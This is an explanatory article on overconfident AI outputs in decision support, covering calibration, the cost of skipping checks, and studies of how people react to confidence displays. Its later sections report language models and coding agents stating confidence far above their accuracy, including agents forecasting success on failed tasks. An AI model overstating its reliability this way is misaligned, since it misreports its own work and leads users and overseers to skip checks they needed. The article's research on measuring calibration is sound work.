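# Overconfident AI outputs in decision support, and how to test for them

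## What overconfidence in an AI output is

An AI output is overconfident when the system presents it as more likely to be right than it is. This matters most in decision support, where a person or an automated process uses the output as advice in making a decision. For example, a nurse may read a suggested urgency level before seeing a patient, or an insurer's software may pay every claim that a fraud model scores as safe. People in these settings have to choose which outputs to check, and they often choose based on the confidence attached to each one. Counting errors is therefore not enough, because the count doesn't show whether that confidence was justified. Most of the vocabulary for describing how well confidence matches accuracy comes from weather forecasting and experiments on human judgment, where researchers compared the two long before language models existed.

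### Confidence, calibration and the gap between them

Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its output being right, expressed in a number, a score or the output's wording. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right. Calibration is agreement between the two, so that 80% of the outputs given with 80% confidence are right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review written for the US Department of Defense, uses the same figure for people. A person is overconfident if only 70% of the statements they assign a probability of .8 are true, and underconfident if 95% are.

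Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. Suppose that a system answers 100 questions with 90% confidence in each answer. If it is calibrated, about 90 answers will be right. If only 75 are right, its overconfidence is 90 − 75 = 15 percentage points, and a user who planned for 10 errors would get 25. If 97 were right, the result would be −7, which is underconfidence of 7 points, and the user would spend more time than necessary checking answers. People are typically about as overconfident as the system with 75 right answers. According to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), they are right on only about 75% of the answers to which they assign a probability of .90.

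A confident error is a wrong output whose confidence is high enough that people or software would act on it without checking it. If an office acts on every answer with a confidence of 90% or more, all 25 wrong answers in the example are confident errors. Calibration makes the number of confident errors predictable, but a calibrated system would still have produced about 10 in this example.

### The forms that confidence takes

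A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, usually produces a score for each category, and the scores are often scaled to add up to 1. This scaling makes the scores look like probabilities, but it does not ensure that 93% of claims with a score of 0.93 for "fraudulent" are fraudulent. Other software may still treat the score as a probability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which deep neural networks' confidence routinely exceeded their accuracy.

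Language models produce something similar for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every candidate token. These probabilities apply to the wording. "Paris", "It is Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer, but the probability is split among them, so a low probability may just mean that the model had several ways to phrase the answer. When the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, the token probability is closer to a confidence in the answer itself.

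A user can also ask the model for a percentage. The model generates this stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence, as text, just as it generates the answer. The percentages need not obey the rules of probability. When Michael and colleagues asked models for a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question, the probabilities did not always add up to 1, and the researchers had to rescale them.

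Much of the confidence that users meet is expressed in words, without a number. "This is a benign lesion" is more confident than "this is probably a benign lesion", but readers have to decide for themselves what probability "probably" stands for. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, published results for forecasts that he had graded by how sure he was. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, the forecasts he graded "almost certain to be verified" were right 98.5% of the time, and those he graded "doubtful" were right 78.7% of the time. Most people would expect doubtful forecasts to be right much less often, but nobody can call that grade underconfident without first deciding what probability "doubtful" stands for. Lichtenstein and colleagues make the same point about a 1958 listening experiment with a purely verbal scale, which could reveal shifts in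 calibration between conditions but not whether any listener was well calibrated.

Some outputs give a plain answer, with neither a number nor a hedge, and a reader is likely to take it as certain. A tester can treat such answers as having 100% confidence, so their overconfidence equals their error rate. If 75 of 100 plain answers are right, they are overconfident by 25 points. This is a convention, since the system gave no figure, but it matches what happens when the reader acts on the answer without checking. In the studies that Koriat and colleagues summarise, even the answers that people gave as absolutely certain were wrong about 20% of the time.

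### Inaccuracy, hallucination and misplaced trust

An AI system is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than its accuracy. This is easy to confuse with inaccuracy, because both result in wrong answers. A system that answers every question at 60% confidence and gets 60% right is calibrated. Few people would let it decide anything alone, but anyone who reads the confidence figure knows to expect four wrong answers in ten. A system with 99% confidence and 95% accuracy is much more accurate but overconfident, because it makes five errors per hundred answers when its stated confidence implies one.

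Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, that separates the two properties almost completely. Each question gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model has to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers then compute the real probability from US Social Security life tables. Since lifespans vary, even the best possible guesses would score only 56.8% on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.8% and Claude Haiku 3 scored 53.0%, so the two models, both since superseded, guessed almost equally well. Gemini's average confidence was 53.4%, while Claude Haiku 3's was 79.8%, almost 27 points above its score. Better guesses could have closed at most 3.8 points of that gap, so most of it came from overstated confidence.

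Hallucination is different from overconfidence, though usage varies. Michael and colleagues include confidence in their definition, describing hallucination as a model confidently reporting falsehoods. The word is more useful to testers if it refers only to fabrication, such as a citation to a court case that never took place. A model can fabricate a case without being overconfident if it adds that it is unsure whether the case exists, so the lawyer knows to look it up. If a model often copies the wrong total from real invoices when it reports 99% confidence, it is badly overconfident even though it has fabricated nothing, and a test that counts only fabrications will miss these errors.

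Finally, excessive trust is a property of the user. A doctor who treats a suggestion marked 60% as settled trusts it too much, however well or badly calibrated the system is. Another doctor may ignore a 99% figure that deserves belief. Overconfident outputs can contribute to misplaced trust, but measuring overconfidence doesn't measure how much users trust the system, and correcting its percentages will do little for a user who never reads them.

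### Why calibration belongs to groups of outputs

One wrong answer given at 90% confidence is almost no evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated system will be wrong on one such answer in ten. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that one false statement assigned a probability of .7 does not invalidate the assessment, but if a judge assigns .7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong with the judge. In the example of 100 answers given at 90%, a calibrated system would make about 10 errors, with a standard deviation of 3 if the answers are independent. Twenty-five errors is five standard deviations above that, too many to attribute to chance.

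The confidence of an AI output can be tested only together with that of other outputs. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a 1982 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid, defines a well-calibrated forecaster by long-run proportions. For example, of the events to which he assigns a probability of 30%, 30% occur. This definition doesn't require a "true" probability of rain for any one day, and Dawid doubted that forecasters could even agree on which days to treat as alike in order to find one. Similarly, we can test whether the answers an AI gives with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time without assuming that any particular answer "really" had a 75% chance of being right.

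Whether a system appears overconfident can therefore depend heavily on how its answers are grouped. In the earlier example of 100 answers at 90% confidence, the system would look perfectly calibrated if 90 were right. But suppose that 80 of the cases were routine and it got 78 of them right, while 20 were unusual and it got 12 right. It is underconfident by 7.5 points on the routine cases. On the unusual ones, its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 30 points. The two gaps cancel in the average, which hides the overconfidence from anyone with an unusual case. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a real example from 1960, in which five trained listeners identified words through noise. All five appeared well calibrated when the results were averaged over the words, but they tended to be overconfident on the hard-to-hear words and underconfident on the clear ones.

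Averages can also hide overconfidence at particular levels of confidence. In *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Plous imagines someone who is 60% confident in half of a set of judgments and 100% confident in the rest, and is right on 80% of each half. Average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, yet the person is wrong on one in five of the answers they call certain.

A fair test groups cases using only what was known before their outcomes. Dawid's theorem says that a forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability will expect to be well calibrated on almost any selection of days, provided that each day is chosen using only what is known before its outcome. Without that condition, a tester could select only the dry days and conclude that every forecast of rain was too high. For an AI system, "scans from older machines" is a fair group, but "cases that the system got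 wrong" is not, because accuracy in that group is zero by definition and any system would look overconfident.

Good calibration, even in every group, isn't enough to make confidence useful. Dawid notes that a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated. A system that is right 75% of the time and attaches 75% confidence to every answer is also calibrated, but its figures don't help users decide which answers to check. It lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. Confidence can also discriminate well without being calibrated. Plous describes a person who is right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time when 70%, 80% and 90% confident, respectively. This person's answers are more often right when confidence is higher, but every confidence figure is 20 points too high.

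### From weather forecasts to three kinds of overconfidence

Modern methods of scoring confidence owe much to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything but their honest estimate. His score is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, and it ranges from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome every time. He warned that forecasters who used only probabilities of zero and one would score worse if their skill did not justify "such statements of extreme confidence". He also compared forecast probabilities with observed frequencies, as calibration tests still do.

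Psychologists have also compared people's confidence with their accuracy, and found that the two matched poorly. Plous recounts experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published in 1977, in which participants judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, close to chance, but their average confidence was 68%. When asked whether certain stocks would rise or fall, participants were right 47% of the time and 65% confident. Overconfidence shrank as the tasks became easier, and above about 80% accuracy people often became underconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that across 16 such experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% but average confidence only from 65% to 86%, so people adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the task, but not enough.

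Knowing a subject did not improve calibration. Psychology graduate students were no better calibrated on questions about psychology than on general-knowledge questions of equal difficulty. Weather forecasters were an exception, and in Weather Bureau data from 1967 and 1968, their probabilities of rain for the nearest forecast period differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only 3 percentage points. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that years of practice with probabilities explained this accuracy, but they thought the effect of training was still an open question.

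By 2008 the word "overconfidence" covered several findings that did not fit together. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted them into three kinds. Overestimation is thinking one has done better than one has, like a student who believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three. Overplacement is wrongly ranking oneself above others. Overprecision is being too sure of what one knows. It shows most clearly when people give ranges for numerical answers. Ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time contain it less than half the time.

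Most tests of AI systems record confidence answer by answer. Such a test detects overestimation and overprecision but cannot tell them apart, because being too sure that an answer is right means overrating both one's performance on that question and the precision of one's knowledge. Moore and Healy call the two "one and the same" in this kind of test. Separating them requires a different question, such as how many of the 100 answers were right and how sure the respondent is of that total. A per-answer test cannot measure overplacement, because it doesn't compare the respondent with anyone else. A tester can't infer overplacement from the other results either. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores while believing that they did worse than others. To check a supplier's claim that its system outperforms the clinicians it advises, a tester would need to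 give both the same cases.

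## Why a confident error does more damage than a hesitant one

A wrong answer does little harm if someone finds the mistake before anyone acts on it. People often use an answer's confidence to decide whether to check it, so two systems that make the same number of errors can do very different amounts of damage.

### When it pays to skip a check

Suppose that a check costs r and catches every error, and that acting on an unchecked error costs L. If an output has a probability p of being right, acting on it unchecked costs (1 − p) × L on average. Checking it costs r whether or not it turns out to be right. Skipping the check is therefore cheaper only when

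(1 − p) × L < r, which is the same as p > 1 − r/L.

With r = 5 and L = 100, the threshold is 1 − 5/100 = 95%. If an output is 97% likely to be right, skipping the check has an expected loss of 3, which is less than the loss of 5 from checking. At 90%, the expected loss is 10, twice the loss from checking. The threshold rises with the loss from an error. If that loss were 1,000, the output would need a 99.5% chance of being right to justify skipping the check.

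Real checks miss some errors, which makes them worth less. If a check catches a share d of errors, the threshold becomes 1 − r/(d × L). With the same costs and a check that catches 80% of errors, the threshold falls slightly, to 93.75%.

The rule requires the actual probability of being right, but users usually have only the system's confidence. They can use that confidence as the probability if the system is calibrated, but if it is overconfident, they will skip checks that were worth doing. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) gives an example in which a leading language model had to name the winner of a 2010 engineering award. It answered "Geoffrey Hinton" with 93% confidence, but the winner was Michio Sugeno. An office that acted on every answer above 90% would have accepted the wrong name.

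### The cost of overconfidence in 1,000 cases

The table below describes a hypothetical system that has advised on 1,000 cases. The last column shows how many errors a calibrated system would make at the same confidence.

| Confidence band | Cases | Mean confidence | Right | Wrong | Wrong if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–65% | 150 | 58% | 84 | 66 | 63 |
| 65–80% | 200 | 73% | 134 | 66 | 54 |
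| 80–95% | 250 | 88% | 195 | 55 | 30 |
| 95–100% | 400 | 98% | 352 | 48 | 8 |

An office with the costs above checks the 600 cases in the lower three bands and acts on the 400 in the high-confidence band without checking them. At a mean confidence of 98%, it expects 8 errors among those 400, which would cost 800. Checking them all would cost 2,000, so skipping the checks looks like a saving of 1,200. But 48 of the answers are wrong, and they cost 4,800, which is 2,800 more than the checks would have cost. Even a check that caught only half of these errors would have been worthwhile, preventing 2,400 of losses for 2,000.

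The lower three bands contain 187 errors, almost four times as many, but the office catches all of them. Checking those bands costs 3,000, which brings the total to 7,800. Checking every case, regardless of confidence, would have cost only 5,000.

Calibrated confidence would have prevented this loss, even if the system had got no more answers right. The next table compares the invented system with two calibrated systems that also get 765 of the 1,000 cases right.

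| System | Unchecked errors | Cost of checks | Cost of unchecked errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 48 | 3,000 | 4,800 | 7,800 |
| Calibrated, same answers | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Calibrated, better discrimination | 8 | 3,000 | 800 | 3,800 |

The first calibrated system gives the same answers as the overconfident one, but its confidence matches its accuracy in each band, at 56%, 67%, 78% and 88%. Since none of these figures reaches 95%, the office checks everything. The second calibrated system also separates right answers from wrong ones better. It gets 392 of the 400 cases in its high-confidence band right, and 373 of the other 600, to which it gives an average confidence of 62%. Compared with the overconfident system, it moves 40 errors from unchecked cases to checked ones. Each move saves 100, which accounts for the entire 4,000 difference between the two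 totals.

### How confidence changes what people do

These calculations assume that the office follows the checking rule exactly. People are less predictable, and many AI answers come without a confidence figure, so users have to judge from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how well they do this. In the study, 301 participants in the United States each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

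In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own token probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Users therefore received little of the useful information that the models' probabilities contained about which answers to doubt.

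The second experiment varied the wording of the explanations. Participants were most confident in answers that began "I am sure", less confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and least confident in those that began "I am not sure". They also believed long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them recognise errors. Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the responses in which the wording matched the model's token probability. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. All three models are now old, and the researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the gaps may differ in everyday use.

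*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found that explanations can raise people's confidence without improving their decisions. In one experiment, participants got 37.0% of a difficult task right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's prediction. When they also saw an explanation, they became more confident, but their accuracy did not improve (48.8%).

Neither study isolates the effect of a wrong confidence figure. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does so by keeping an AI's accuracy fixed and changing only its displayed confidence. The study asked 126 people to decide whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group,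 but its average displayed confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

Participants switched to the AI's answer more often when it seemed more confident. This adoption rate was 40% in the underconfident group, 57% in the calibrated group and 70% in the overconfident group. The overconfident group also switched to wrong answers more often, so the AI improved their accuracy by only 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 points in the calibrated group. Only 11 of the 42 people in the overconfident group noticed that the AI's confidence was too high.

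Telling users about the AI's overconfidence did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues described the AI's calibration to another 126 people and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks. About 74% of those with the overconfident AI now recognised its overconfidence, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones. Their accuracy improved by 8.0 points, which was not significantly different from the 7.2 points without the warning.

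People can learn to correct for overconfidence if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants saw an AI's answers and confidence over 50 trials and judged whether each answer was right. The AI was right half the time, and participants had no other useful information, so they could improve only by learning what the confidence figures meant. In the first ten trials, people with an overconfident AI judged 55% of answers correctly, compared with 62% for those whose AI had standard confidence. By the last ten trials, the figures were 87% and 86%.

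Participants in this experiment got unusually good feedback. They learned immediately after every trial whether they had been right, and the confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower will default, and an office that doesn't check its high-confidence cases may never learn which of them were wrong. Li and colleagues gave no feedback in the main part of their experiments, to imitate work where the right answer isn't immediately available.

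### Whether users ignore confidence displays

Overstated confidence does harm only if users respond to it, and some studies find that they respond weakly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI displayed high certainty, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Experts may pay little attention to the advice itself. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* kept their own decision in 85.6% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, but switched to the AI's advice in only 10% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong.

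High confidence can even make people less likely to follow an AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were truthful, with help from a fictitious lie detector. The higher the detector's stated confidence, the further participants departed from its judgment, especially when it classified a statement as a lie. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to accuse someone of lying, and found that participants' overestimation of their own ability to detect lies explained part of the effect. These participants reacted to the confidence display in the opposite way from the people judging city photos.

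A display can also change how much people check without changing how often they agree with the AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), uncertainty cues on individual tokens made participants agree with a language model more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Relation-level cues did not increase agreement, but participants who saw them clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They may have treated the cues as a substitute for checking the answer elsewhere.

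The objection is therefore right about some users and some displays, and an organisation would need a trial with its own users to know whether it applies to them. Its strength also depends on how well users can judge for themselves. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of medical studies, found that incorrect AI advice often lowered diagnostic performance, but that experts were less likely to follow it. The objection doesn't apply to automated processes. If payment software approves every claim with a confidence above 95%, overstated confidence directly causes more wrong payments.

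### Whether higher accuracy removes the problem

The benefit of higher accuracy depends on where the improvement occurs. If the invented system got 35 more cases right in the lower three bands, its accuracy would rise from 76.5% to 80%, but the office would still pay 7,800 because it already catches every error in those bands.

If accuracy in the high-confidence band rose from 88% to 94%, the loss would shrink, but the 24 remaining errors would still cost 2,400, more than the 2,000 for checking. Once accuracy passed 95%, skipping the checks would cost less than doing them, even though the stated confidence of 98% might still be too high. High enough accuracy can therefore make overconfidence harmless for a particular use. But if the office used the same system for decisions in which an error cost 1,000, accuracy would have to pass 99.5% to justify skipping the checks, and the remaining overconfidence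 could matter again.

High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration either. When Chhikara tested GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o on trivia questions, they were almost equally accurate, like the two models in LifeEval, with 90.4% and 89.7% right. But their average gaps between confidence and accuracy were 2.5 and 7.1 percentage points, respectively.

A headline accuracy figure can also include many outputs that nobody would have acted on. In a 2026 trial of live facial recognition, Western Australia Police reported eight incorrect alerts from more than 905,000 scanned faces, an error rate of 0.0009%. But the system produced only 209 alerts, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, so almost 4% of them were wrong. The second figure is the relevant one for an officer deciding whether to stop someone after an alert. These numbers don't show whether the system was overconfident,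 but they do show that overall accuracy may reveal little about the outputs people act on.

### Whether underconfidence costs as much

In the city-photo experiment, underconfidence was about as harmful as overconfidence. The underconfident AI improved participants' accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 7.2 points for the overconfident one. The similarity is unsurprising, because rejecting a right suggestion and accepting a wrong one each led to one mislabelled photo.

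When users respond to low confidence by checking, underconfidence leads to unnecessary checks, which can waste at most r per case. Overconfidence leads to missed checks, which can increase the loss by as much as L − r per case. In the running example, those limits are 5 and 95. They would be equal only if the loss from a check were half the loss from an error.

Suppose 400 answers are 98% accurate but the system gives them only 88% confidence. The office will check them all for 2,000, when acting on them unchecked would have cost 800, so it wastes 1,200. In the high-confidence band of the running example, where confidence is 10 points too high rather than 10 points too low, the office loses 2,800.

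Underconfidence is also easier to discover than overconfidence. If the office checks those 400 answers, it will find that 392 were right and can decide to check fewer in future. An office that acts on overconfident answers without checking them has no record of how many were right.

Underconfidence can be just as harmful if users reject hesitant answers without checking them. A doctor who dismisses a correct but hesitant warning may miss the same disease as one who accepts a confident but false reassurance. The dermatologists' reluctance to accept correct advice shows that such losses can be large, although the experiment does not show that the AI's confidence caused their reluctance. Where users cannot check an answer and must either accept or reject it, a tester has good reason to treat overconfidence and underconfidence as equally serious.

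### A wrongful arrest in Florida

In November 2023, witnesses reported that a man had tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A facial recognition search pointed to Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), deputies arrested him at his home in August 2024, although he had never visited Jacksonville Beach. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that the authorities later cleared him. Dillon is now suing the city, two of its officers and two sheriffs. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that police let the software "stand in for an investigation".

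The search had returned a score of 93. Police called it a "93% match", according to News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026), and Reason writes that the police report gave it as 93 percent confidence that the suspect was Dillon. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls it a similarity score, which measures how alike two faces look to the algorithm. It is not the probability that they belong to the same person. If a search returned two different people with scores of 93, they could not both have a 93% chance of being the suspect. Lookalikes are a real possibility in a database of about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driver's licence photos.

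The case shows an error and apparently a misreading of the score, since the wording Reason attributes to the police report is a stronger claim than the score. It does not show that the software was overconfident, because a single wrong result could not establish that even if 93 had been a probability.

Even a true probability of 93% would not have justified skipping further investigation. It is below the 95% threshold in the running example, which assumes that an error is only 20 times as bad as having to do a check, and a wrongful arrest is surely far worse than that. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the system, makes a similar point in Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, saying that results are never "matches" and require independent investigation.

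Police showed a witness a photo line-up, but this was a poor check on facial recognition. As ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* argues, anyone the software wrongly selects will usually look like the suspect, so a witness is likely to make the same mistake. Other evidence did not depend on Dillon's face. The suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, while Dillon lived five hours away, and a search of licence plate records found no trace of his car nearby. His lawyers allege that police left these facts out of their arrest warrant application.

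## How overconfident current systems are, and why

In the running example, confidence in the top band was 10 points too high. Published tests of language models have found gaps of that size and much larger ones, but also underconfidence. The result depends on the model, the difficulty of the questions and how the model has to report its confidence.

### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, following a preregistered analysis plan. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 percentage points. When the results are weighted by the number of questions, both averages are lower, about 81% and 72%, but the gap is the same.

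This overall figure combines overconfidence on some sets with underconfidence on others. The table shows the averages for the 11 models. Its last column uses unrounded figures.

| Question set | Task | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is right | 69% | 52% | +17 |
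| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% | −12 |

On HaluEval, unlike the other sets, the models rated answers that the researchers supplied instead of giving their own. About half of the supplied answers were deliberately wrong. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence across all the supplied answers was 96%, although only 52% were right. GPT-o3's average confidence was 54%.

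Models also differed widely on the logic puzzles. GPT-4o was 86% confident but got only 36% right, a gap of 50 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 98% confident and got 97% right. GPT-o3 was just as accurate as Gemini but only 82% confident. An average over models is therefore a poor estimate for any one of them.

The logic results come from only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the researchers kept only questions for which every model gave a usable response. They also dropped 54 responses, a small number for a study of this size, that expressed doubt with phrases such as "maybe".

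### What happens when only the difficulty changes

The six sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so comparing them cannot show that difficulty itself causes overconfidence. LifeEval, the life-expectancy test described earlier, avoids this problem because its task stays the same and only the required precision changes.

When the models' guesses had to be within one year of the correct answer, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability that they were right was 9.6%. When the guesses had to be within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The same models were overconfident by almost 25 points on the hardest version and underconfident by more than 11 on the easiest. This pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect, also appeared in the experiments on people that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed.

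Reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of working before they answer, were much less overconfident on this test. The five in the study averaged 53.5% confidence and a score of 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models scored almost as well, averaging 52.8%, but their average confidence was 66.5%.

Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the official life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the responses for signs of this and found strong evidence in about 71% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, but in fewer than 1% of those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The two Claude models' average confidence was still within about 4 points of their scores, so memorization can't explain the whole advantage. On the logic puzzles, however, they were overconfident by 39 and 26 points, so good calibration on one task did not carry over to another.

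### Newer models that could decline to answer

More recent evidence comes from tests that let a model decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA test. The instructions explained the scoring. In one version, answering raised the expected score only if the answer was more than 75% likely to be right. In another, the threshold was 90%.

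In both versions, all four models would have scored higher by declining every question, so fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right in the first version and fewer than 90% in the second. The models declined more often when the threshold rose, but not often enough. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. A model may instead have estimated its chances well but failed to apply the scoring rule. These scores are consistent with both explanations.

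AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, includes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to second-hand figures on the website Live in the Future. The website also reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly. Out of 100 questions, it would therefore get 57 right and 37 wrong, and decline about 6. The model seldom declines when it lacks the right answer, although most of the answers it gives are right.

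Neither test compares a stated percentage with accuracy, so neither shows whether the 9-point gap in the older models has narrowed. Developers have since released newer models, so a tester cannot assume that any of these figures apply to the system under test.

### Agents that forecast their own success

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading files, editing code and running programs. Confidence in a single action is hard to define because several next steps may be acceptable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore treats an agent's confidence at any step as a forecast that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. A tester can compare this forecast with the final outcome.

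*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents' forecasts of success with actual results on 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent attempted each task, and a separate agent using the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work.

| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast a quarter of the way through | Forecast three quarters of the way through | Forecast after the work |
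|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The final forecasts were 34 to 55 points too high, and a solved task had a higher forecast than a failed one only 51% to 58% of the time. An office that used these forecasts to decide which code to review would do little better than choosing at random.

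Forecasts of success fell while the agents worked, and Claude's became 10 points too low. They fell on successful tasks as well as failed ones, and the averages for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other throughout, so a drop in confidence was little use as a warning of failure.

Seeing the finished work did not improve the forecasts either. Forecasts made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterward, although the difference for each model could have been due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code makes the agent reviewing it more confident. In one task, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting. After the work, a reviewing agent said the logic "seems sound" and gave 82%, but the code failed.

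The researchers then told the reviewing agents to search for bugs before giving a forecast, which reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the forecasts fell by almost the same amount for working and broken code, so the search lowered them without making them more informative. Forecasts from the other two models fell more for broken code, but 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance.

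All of these tasks were hard, and the hard-easy effect suggests that the gaps would be smaller on easier work.

### Confidence that responds too little to difficulty

Researchers have proposed several causes of overconfidence, and more than one may affect the same system. The simplest is that a model's confidence does not fall enough when a question gets harder. Between the easiest and hardest versions of LifeEval, the true probability of a right guess fell by 82 percentage points, but the models' confidence fell by only 46.

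This can happen even if a model has no tendency to exaggerate. If confidence is only a rough signal of accuracy, it will change too little with difficulty, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. If confidence moved in a straight line between the two LifeEval results, models would be overconfident on questions where the true probability of a correct answer is below about 66% and underconfident where it is higher.

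This also means the average overconfidence in a test depends on the mix of questions. Michael and colleagues accept that their 9-point gap is partly a result of including enough hard questions, but they don't think this fully explains it. A model may also lack a relevant fact and have no sign that it is missing.

The agents' forecasts suggest that weak sensitivity to difficulty, as seen in LifeEval, explains only part of their overconfidence. On the straight line from LifeEval, tasks with success rates of 22% to 35% would receive forecasts of 41% to 48%, but the agents' final forecasts were 61% to 77%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different.

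### Training on human preferences

Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, they train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, they adjust the base model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but widened the average gap between token probabilities and accuracy by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the chat format, which labels each message as the user's or the assistant's, added another 2.7 points to the gap.

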